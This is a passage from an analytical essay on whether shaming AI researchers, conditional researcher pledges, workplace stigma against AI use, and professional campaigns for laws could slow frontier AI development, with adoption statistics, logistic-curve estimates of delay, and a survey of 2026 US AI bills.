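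Miller's better examples, human cloning and intelligence research, never offered such profits. A stigma that only raises costs can still make a ban more likely if it changes the law, as the Oxford study suggests. Voters and legislators are therefore more important targets than the researchers' friends.

### Whether shame persuades

Shaming may make people more resistant instead of deterring them. An alignment researcher at OpenAI read the 2025 debate, in which participants had discussed Nazi war criminals. He replied that he was one of the people the tactic was aimed at and that it only made him less willing to talk to those who used it. He compared it to the methods of the animal-rights group PETA, which he thought were ineffective.

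One person's reaction is weak evidence, and a person who feels ashamed has a reason to say that shame doesn't work. Miller answered that a decade of friendly conversation with AI companies had failed, so there was little goodwill left to lose. Others who agreed with him about the danger proposed a milder version that would call the work evil but not the worker, because people can leave a job more easily than they can escape a judgment of their character.

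Disapproval also has to come from people whose opinion the researcher cares about. In the tipping model, a worker's expected penalty shrinks as more of the people around them do the same thing. Many AI researchers live and work mostly among other people in technology, so a stranger's contempt may matter very little to them. Bengio's letter has a better chance of influencing them than Miller's speeches, because he belongs to the group whose respect they want.

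Miller has also tried to recruit conservatives. At a conference in 2025 he called AI developers traitors to their species, their nation and their faith. A critic warned that liberals may start defending AI if people come to see hostility to it as a conservative cause. Miller said he wanted to appeal to each side through its own values. That is possible, but each side soon hears the arguments made to the other.

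People sympathetic to the proposal also disagree about whom to shun. In an exchange with Miller, one sympathiser accepted a stigma on people responsible for building frontier systems, but not on everyone associated with AI, such as developers of self-driving cars or people trying to make the systems safer. Miller agreed about the cars, but he regards much of the companies' safety work as public relations. People who share his aim would therefore still treat Carlsmith in opposite ways. The professional refusals that lasted mostly had a clear line, but this one has none for the most important case, safety work at the companies.

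### A promise that binds only if others join

A researcher who resigns alone makes the whole sacrifice and barely changes the pace of AI development. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, tries to solve this with a conditional pledge. Each signer would promise to stop advancing AI capabilities for at least K months, but only if at least N employees of every frontier company signed too. They could take leave, walk out, or keep working but do only safety research. The proposal leaves N and K open and suggests first surveying employees about which version they would accept.

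A website would check that signers worked at the companies and would keep their names secret unless the pledge took effect. Until then it would publish only the number of signers at each company, without naming the companies. The pledge would lapse if too few people signed, which solves the assurance game by making it safe for each person to commit.

The inspiration for the proposal was a moratorium among biologists on creating "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Those biologists were giving up a line of research that interested them, whereas AI researchers would risk their jobs, and those on H-1B visas would have 60 days to find another sponsoring employer if they lost those jobs. The author also knows of no way to confirm that someone works at a company without some risk that the company will find out.

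The trigger is hard to meet because all seven listed companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek) must reach N signers. If each had an independent 80% chance of doing so, the chance that all seven would is 21%. Hardly anyone from xAI signed "Pacing the Frontier", and researchers in China might face worse than dismissal for signing. Leaving out the two Chinese companies would raise the chance only to 33%.

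Even a successful stoppage would do little to slow AI development directly. If 10% of researchers stopped work for six months and the companies replaced none of them, the industry would lose about nine days of progress. The main effect would be on governments and the public, who may assume that AI can't be so dangerous if experts keep building it. The author argues that the pledge would help even if it failed, since it would show that the industry can't restrain itself. But if few researchers signed, legislators might just as easily conclude that researchers aren't very worried.

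Signers would also be better protected if they belonged to a union. A commenter on *what if ai safety employees unionised* notes that ordinary union contracts already cover much of what they would need, including limits on dismissal, help with immigration, strike funds and rules that let shares keep vesting during a strike.

A whole company could also pause conditionally. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a version in which a company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes the research if its rivals don't follow. Because the company defines the pause itself, it needn't wait for an agreement. Irving thinks this may be easier than getting companies to promise to pause if others do, since that promise would require them to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals. The employees' pledge avoids some of that ambiguity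 by counting signatures, although a signature doesn't prove that the person will stop work.

### Companies in other countries

American disapproval has little effect on researchers in China. In 2023 Miller could answer this objection by saying that the United States was the only serious contender. That is no longer true, although Chinese companies are still behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was released on 23 October 2026. According to a commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), an American model had passed its score on a combined index of benchmarks six months earlier, on 23 April. In December the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public models.

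Abu Baker concludes that American companies could slow down for, say, a month without losing the lead. That seems right on either estimate. Of the slowdowns in the table above, only the one in which half of all researchers refuse would cause a delay of three months or more in a year. The objection about China is therefore weak against the modest delays that stigma might plausibly cause, but much stronger against the near-total halt that Miller hopes for, which would need either a similar stigma in China or a treaty.

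### When AI does the research

Researchers who refuse to work on frontier AI can slow it only as long as companies need them. Suppose people do a share h of the research, AI systems do the rest, and each can substitute for the other. The slowdown is then 1 − (1 − h × f(1 − r))^a. If half of all researchers refuse (f = 0.5) and companies replace a fifth of them (r = 0.2), the slowdown is 23% when people do all the research, 11% when they do half and 4% when they do a fifth.

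The companies could also give the tasks of people who leave to AI, which would raise r. But AI may be unable to do some essential tasks, such as deciding which experiments deserve the computing power. People who do those tasks would then become harder to replace, and a few of them could hold up everything else by refusing to work. This would last only until AI learned to do those tasks too.

According to the conditional pledge, companies still need their researchers, but the time in which those researchers could have a major impact may be running out. The same worry comes up in the discussion of unions, where one participant mentions talk that AI could be improving itself within nine months. Miller's essay allowed up to 20 years for a backlash to form. If AI takes over most of the research in the next few years, a stigma on AI researchers would have to grow much faster than that to affect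 the pace of development, while a stigma on investors, suppliers or the companies themselves could still matter afterwards.

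## How much norms could change the pace of AI deployment

In Almog's study, an evaluator's presence cut freelancers' reliance on AI by about a seventh. If disapproval slowed the spread of AI by the same proportion, adoption would take roughly six months longer among PC game developers and a year and a half longer among American companies. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, because nobody has measured how much stigma affects the speed at which AI spreads. A delay of that size would probably do little to slow frontier AI. Professional norms could have more effect by helping to produce laws, though most of the recent political pressure for AI laws in the United States has come from other concerns.

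### How many workers and firms use AI

Two surveys track AI use among American workers. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* reports how often employees use AI in their jobs, and Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises* gives the figures from a year earlier. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* gives quarterly results from the other survey, which asks whether people use generative AI for their job. For companies, the US Census Bureau sends a questionnaire to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the answers. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) gives the annual figures for the European Union.

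| Who | What counts as use | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American employees | AI at work a few times a year or more | 45% (August 2025) | 53% (August 2026) |
| American employees | AI at work a few times a week or more | 23% (August 2025) | 32% (August 2026) |
| American workers aged 18 to 64 | Generative AI for their job | 37.4% (third quarter of 2025) | 45.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
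| American firms with employees | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| EU firms with at least ten employees | Any AI technology | 13.5% (2024) | 20% (2025) |

The share in the survey of generative AI has since fallen to 40.5% in August 2026, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Gallup's total did not fall over the same months. It was 52% in the second quarter, according to Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026), and 53% in August. The drop may therefore be sampling error, and one new survey is weak evidence of a trend.

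The figures for firms look low partly because the Census Bureau counts every firm equally, whatever its size. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI in the autumn of 2026, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI the previous winter, but these firms employed 32% of workers.

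The share also depends on how the question is worded. Until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) points out that the share jumped from about 10% to about 18% when the bureau broadened the question to any business function. That is more than a year's ordinary growth. In October 2026 an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI, and the share was 25.0% by the start of November. Any estimate of growth has to use answers to a single version of the question.

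Executives give much higher figures. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms used AI. But the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. In the Harvard tracker, workers spent 5.3% of working hours using generative AI in August 2026, and it saved 2.1% of working time.

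*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes generative AI adoption as "widespread but shallow". In most occupations, fewer than half of workers use it, so many people don't use it while others doing very similar work do. Stigma could explain some of that difference, as could habit, training and employers who provide no tools.

Firms seem to predict their own AI adoption fairly well. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that about 9% of American firms expected at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and that adoption in June matched the expectation. The following winter, firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months, and the actual share in July was 21.5% to 21.8%. Managers had apparently accounted for any stigma in their firms when they made these predictions.

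### How long a norm could delay adoption

New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. One reason is that people learn about a tool from those who already use it. When there are few users, few people can pass it on, and when nearly everyone has adopted it, few people are left to persuade. The simplest version is the logistic curve, where p is the share of users and r is a constant:

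growth in p per year = r × p × (1 − p)

If r is 1, the share grows by about 9 percentage points a year when it is 10%, 25 points when it is 50% and 9 points again when it is 90%. Percentage points are therefore a poor guide to whether adoption is speeding up. The odds, p / (1 − p), are a better guide. They give the number of users for each non-user, and on a logistic curve their natural logarithm (the log-odds) rises by exactly r every year.

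Going from 10% to 90% raises the odds from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so this takes 4.39 / r years.

CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports that the share of new Steam games disclosing AI content rose from 1.7% in January 2024 to 49.9% in October 2026. The log-odds of disclosure therefore rose from −4.06 to 0.00 in two and three-quarter years, or by 1.47 a year. At that rate, the share would take about 3.0 years to go from 10% to 90%. If a norm cut the rate by 14%, to 1.27, the same rise would take about 3.5 years, or about six months longer.

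The 14% comes from Almog's experiment, where everyone already had the AI's advice. It measures reliance on that advice, not how quickly a tool spreads from one person to another, and the effect on spread could be much smaller or larger.

Disclosures also don't measure use directly. 3DM's *2026年10月Steam新作AI内容比例升至49.9%* (2026) stresses that nobody has independently checked which games contain AI content, and that a disclosure may cover only minor uses such as temporary textures. If developers have become more willing to admit to using AI, part of the rise in disclosures comes from weakening stigma and would have happened even if use had stayed the same.

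Other starting points and other measures give slower growth, and so a longer delay from the same 14%:

| What is spreading | Rise in log-odds a year | Time from 10% to 90% | Time with the rate cut by 14% | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI disclosures on Steam, January 2024 to October 2026 | 1.47 | 3.0 years | 3.5 years | 6 months |
| AI disclosures on Steam, October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.02 | 4.3 years | 5.0 years | 8 months |
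| AI use by American firms, November 2025 to October 2026 | 0.50 | 8.7 years | 10.1 years | 17 months |
| AI use by EU firms, 2024 to 2025 | 0.47 | 9.3 years | 10.8 years | 18 months |

A 17-month delay would build up over a decade, so the effect would be small at first. If American firms kept adopting AI at the 2026 rate, 47% would be using it in October 2028, compared with 44% if the rate were 14% lower. It would be hard to detect that difference in a survey, let alone attribute it to stigma.

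These figures already reflect some disapproval, since colleagues were rating AI users lower throughout the period. If stigma made Steam's growth rate of 1.47 14% lower than it would otherwise have been, then without stigma adoption would have gone from 10% to 90% in just under 2.6 years instead of 3.0, a difference of about five months.

If disapproval has cut the use of generative AI by 14%, workers would spend about 6.2% of their hours using it without that disapproval, rather than 5.3%. If the time they save rose in proportion, they would save around eight more minutes in a 40-hour week.

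A norm could have a larger effect than these calculations suggest if it changed the shape of the adoption curve instead of slowing it evenly. The logistic curve assumes that everyone adopts eventually. If a fifth of firms never did, because their customers or staff would not accept it, adoption would level off at 80% and never reach 90%. A norm could also hold back nearly all use until a tipping point, as in the tipping model's imaginary office, where use stayed at zero for eight years and then rose to 100%. That can still happen for particular tasks, such as diagnosis or judicial opinions, but it's too late for AI use in general, because more than half of American employees have already tried it at work.

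Clinicians at Johns Hopkins imposed by far the largest competence penalty, so if the penalty determines the pace of adoption, physicians should be slow to adopt AI. American Medical Association figures put adoption among physicians at 38% in 2023 and 72% in early 2026. That implies a rise in log-odds of between 0.5 and 0.7 a year, at least as fast as among American firms in general. The comparison is loose, because it compares individual doctors with whole companies and the association lengthened its list of applications. Still, it gives no sign that a harsh penalty halves the rate of adoption.

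### From workplace use to frontier investment

Slower adoption could slow frontier AI development by reducing its funding. If companies use less AI, AI developers earn less revenue, investors expect lower profits, and less money is available for chips and researchers, though each of these effects is weaker than it looks.

Investors pay for profits they expect over many years, so a delay costs them only the return they could have earned while waiting. If they discount future profits at 10% a year, delaying all profits by six months lowers their present value by about 5%, and a 17-month delay lowers it by about 13%. At 30% a year, which investors might demand from a risky young company, the reductions are about 12% and 31%. These are upper estimates, because slower adoption would delay early revenue by much less than later revenue.

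Revenue also depends more on heavy users than on the hesitant users stigma is most likely to deter. Daily use is highest in technology, at 44% of employees, followed by finance at 29% and professional services at 24%, while Gallup's other seven industries range from 8% to 17%. Butler and colleagues found no penalty among engineers at Microsoft, which is in the industry that uses AI most. An AI company loses very little when a copywriter cancels a chatbot subscription to avoid colleagues' contempt, compared with what it earns from a software team whose agents run all day.

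Competition weakens the link further. A company that expects its rivals to keep building has a reason to keep spending when sales disappoint, because it could fall behind by cutting back. Government demand, such as the Pentagon's contracts, doesn't depend on workplace norms, and American norms don't constrain Chinese companies. AI companies may themselves be some of the biggest customers for AI, and their staff are unlikely to lose standing for using it.

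The opposite case starts from how little AI has done so far for many companies that buy it. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, and much of the investment in AI depends on such expectations. If employees keep their use shallow or hidden, managers may never see the gains and may decline to renew their AI contracts. If investors then suddenly lost confidence, a small shortfall in use would do far more damage than the discounting suggests.

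Even if a 14% fall in use cut AI companies' research spending by the full 14%, which is a generous assumption, progress would slow by about 7%, and a year's progress would take about a month longer. This assumes that progress scales with the square root of spending, as the refusal arithmetic assumed it does with the number of researchers. A collapse in funding would slow progress much more, but workplace stigma would be unlikely to be the main cause, because it has been present throughout the boom.

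Public hostility can slow AI deployment more directly, because AI companies need somewhere to put their data centres. Data Center Watch, an American research project, counted $64 billion of projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. But residents mostly objected to noise, water use and electricity bills, and professional norms had little to do with their opposition. A data centre that one county rejects may also go to another.

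### From norms to law

Workers can use AI and still vote for politicians who would restrict it. When Semafor reported Gallup's figures for the second quarter of 2026, it noted that Americans' apprehension about AI was not stopping them from using it at work. The share of workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose seven points in a year to 27% (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Someone who refuses to use AI may lose a promotion to a colleague who uses it. Voting for stricter rules would not hurt that person at work, and the rules would apply to the colleague too.

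Professional bodies can turn a shared objection into law. In August 2025 Illinois barred companies from offering AI as therapy and barred therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers had campaigned for the law. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, a line close to the one physicians draw between paperwork and diagnosis. The law led at least one company to stop offering its therapy app, Ash, to people in Illinois, which a therapist's disapproval could not have done.

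Social workers deserve a good deal of the credit for Illinois's limits on AI therapy, but other factors contributed. The state already required a licence to practise therapy, so legislators were extending an existing rule to machines. Reports of chatbots giving dangerous advice to vulnerable people had alarmed the public, and Nevada had passed similar limits two months earlier. Therapists also have an income to protect, so their campaign can't be attributed to a professional norm alone. The law also doesn't stop people from telling a general-purpose chatbot about their depression, which may be the more common use.

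Other campaigns have had mixed results. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, supported a 2024 California law on contract terms that let a digital replica do work the performer would otherwise have done in person. The law makes such a term unenforceable if it lacks a reasonably specific description of the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union to negotiate it. This gave performers outside the union a weaker version of what its members had won by striking. The Teamsters, who represent truck drivers, persuaded California's legislature in 2023 and again in 2024 to require a human operator in heavy driverless trucks, but the governor vetoed both bills. In Utah, the medical board opposed the prescription chatbot, but the state went ahead. A profession's objection seems to become law when politicians already share it and few powerful people would lose much from the restriction.

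The influence of professional norms is hard to find in the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, an analysis by the law firm WilmerHale. None of these is a complaint about colleagues who use AI. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, from the newsletter Transformer, concluded that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong legislation had become much more likely.

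AI researchers have had more influence on what the bills contain. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals before Congress, each of which would set up evaluations and let a Commerce Department regulator block dangerous models. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding safety standards. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow.

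Much of this began as voluntary practice or as a demand from inside the field. AI companies were testing models for dangerous capabilities before any law required it, and more than 1,100 of their employees had asked for ways to pace development. Researchers' norms supplied many of the ideas, but worries about jobs, children and household bills probably gave politicians more reason to act. Without the researchers, Congress might still be writing AI laws, but those laws would probably deal less with frontier models and more with chatbots and data centres.

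If approval under the MONITOR Act took three months, each model would reach customers about three months later, but the company could keep training the next one in the meantime. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow would slow development itself for as long as it lasted, which no workplace norm could do. But it would come slowly, because most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after the act became law. Even if the new Congress passed it in its first three months and President Trump signed it, those measures would not take effect until the autumn of 2028.
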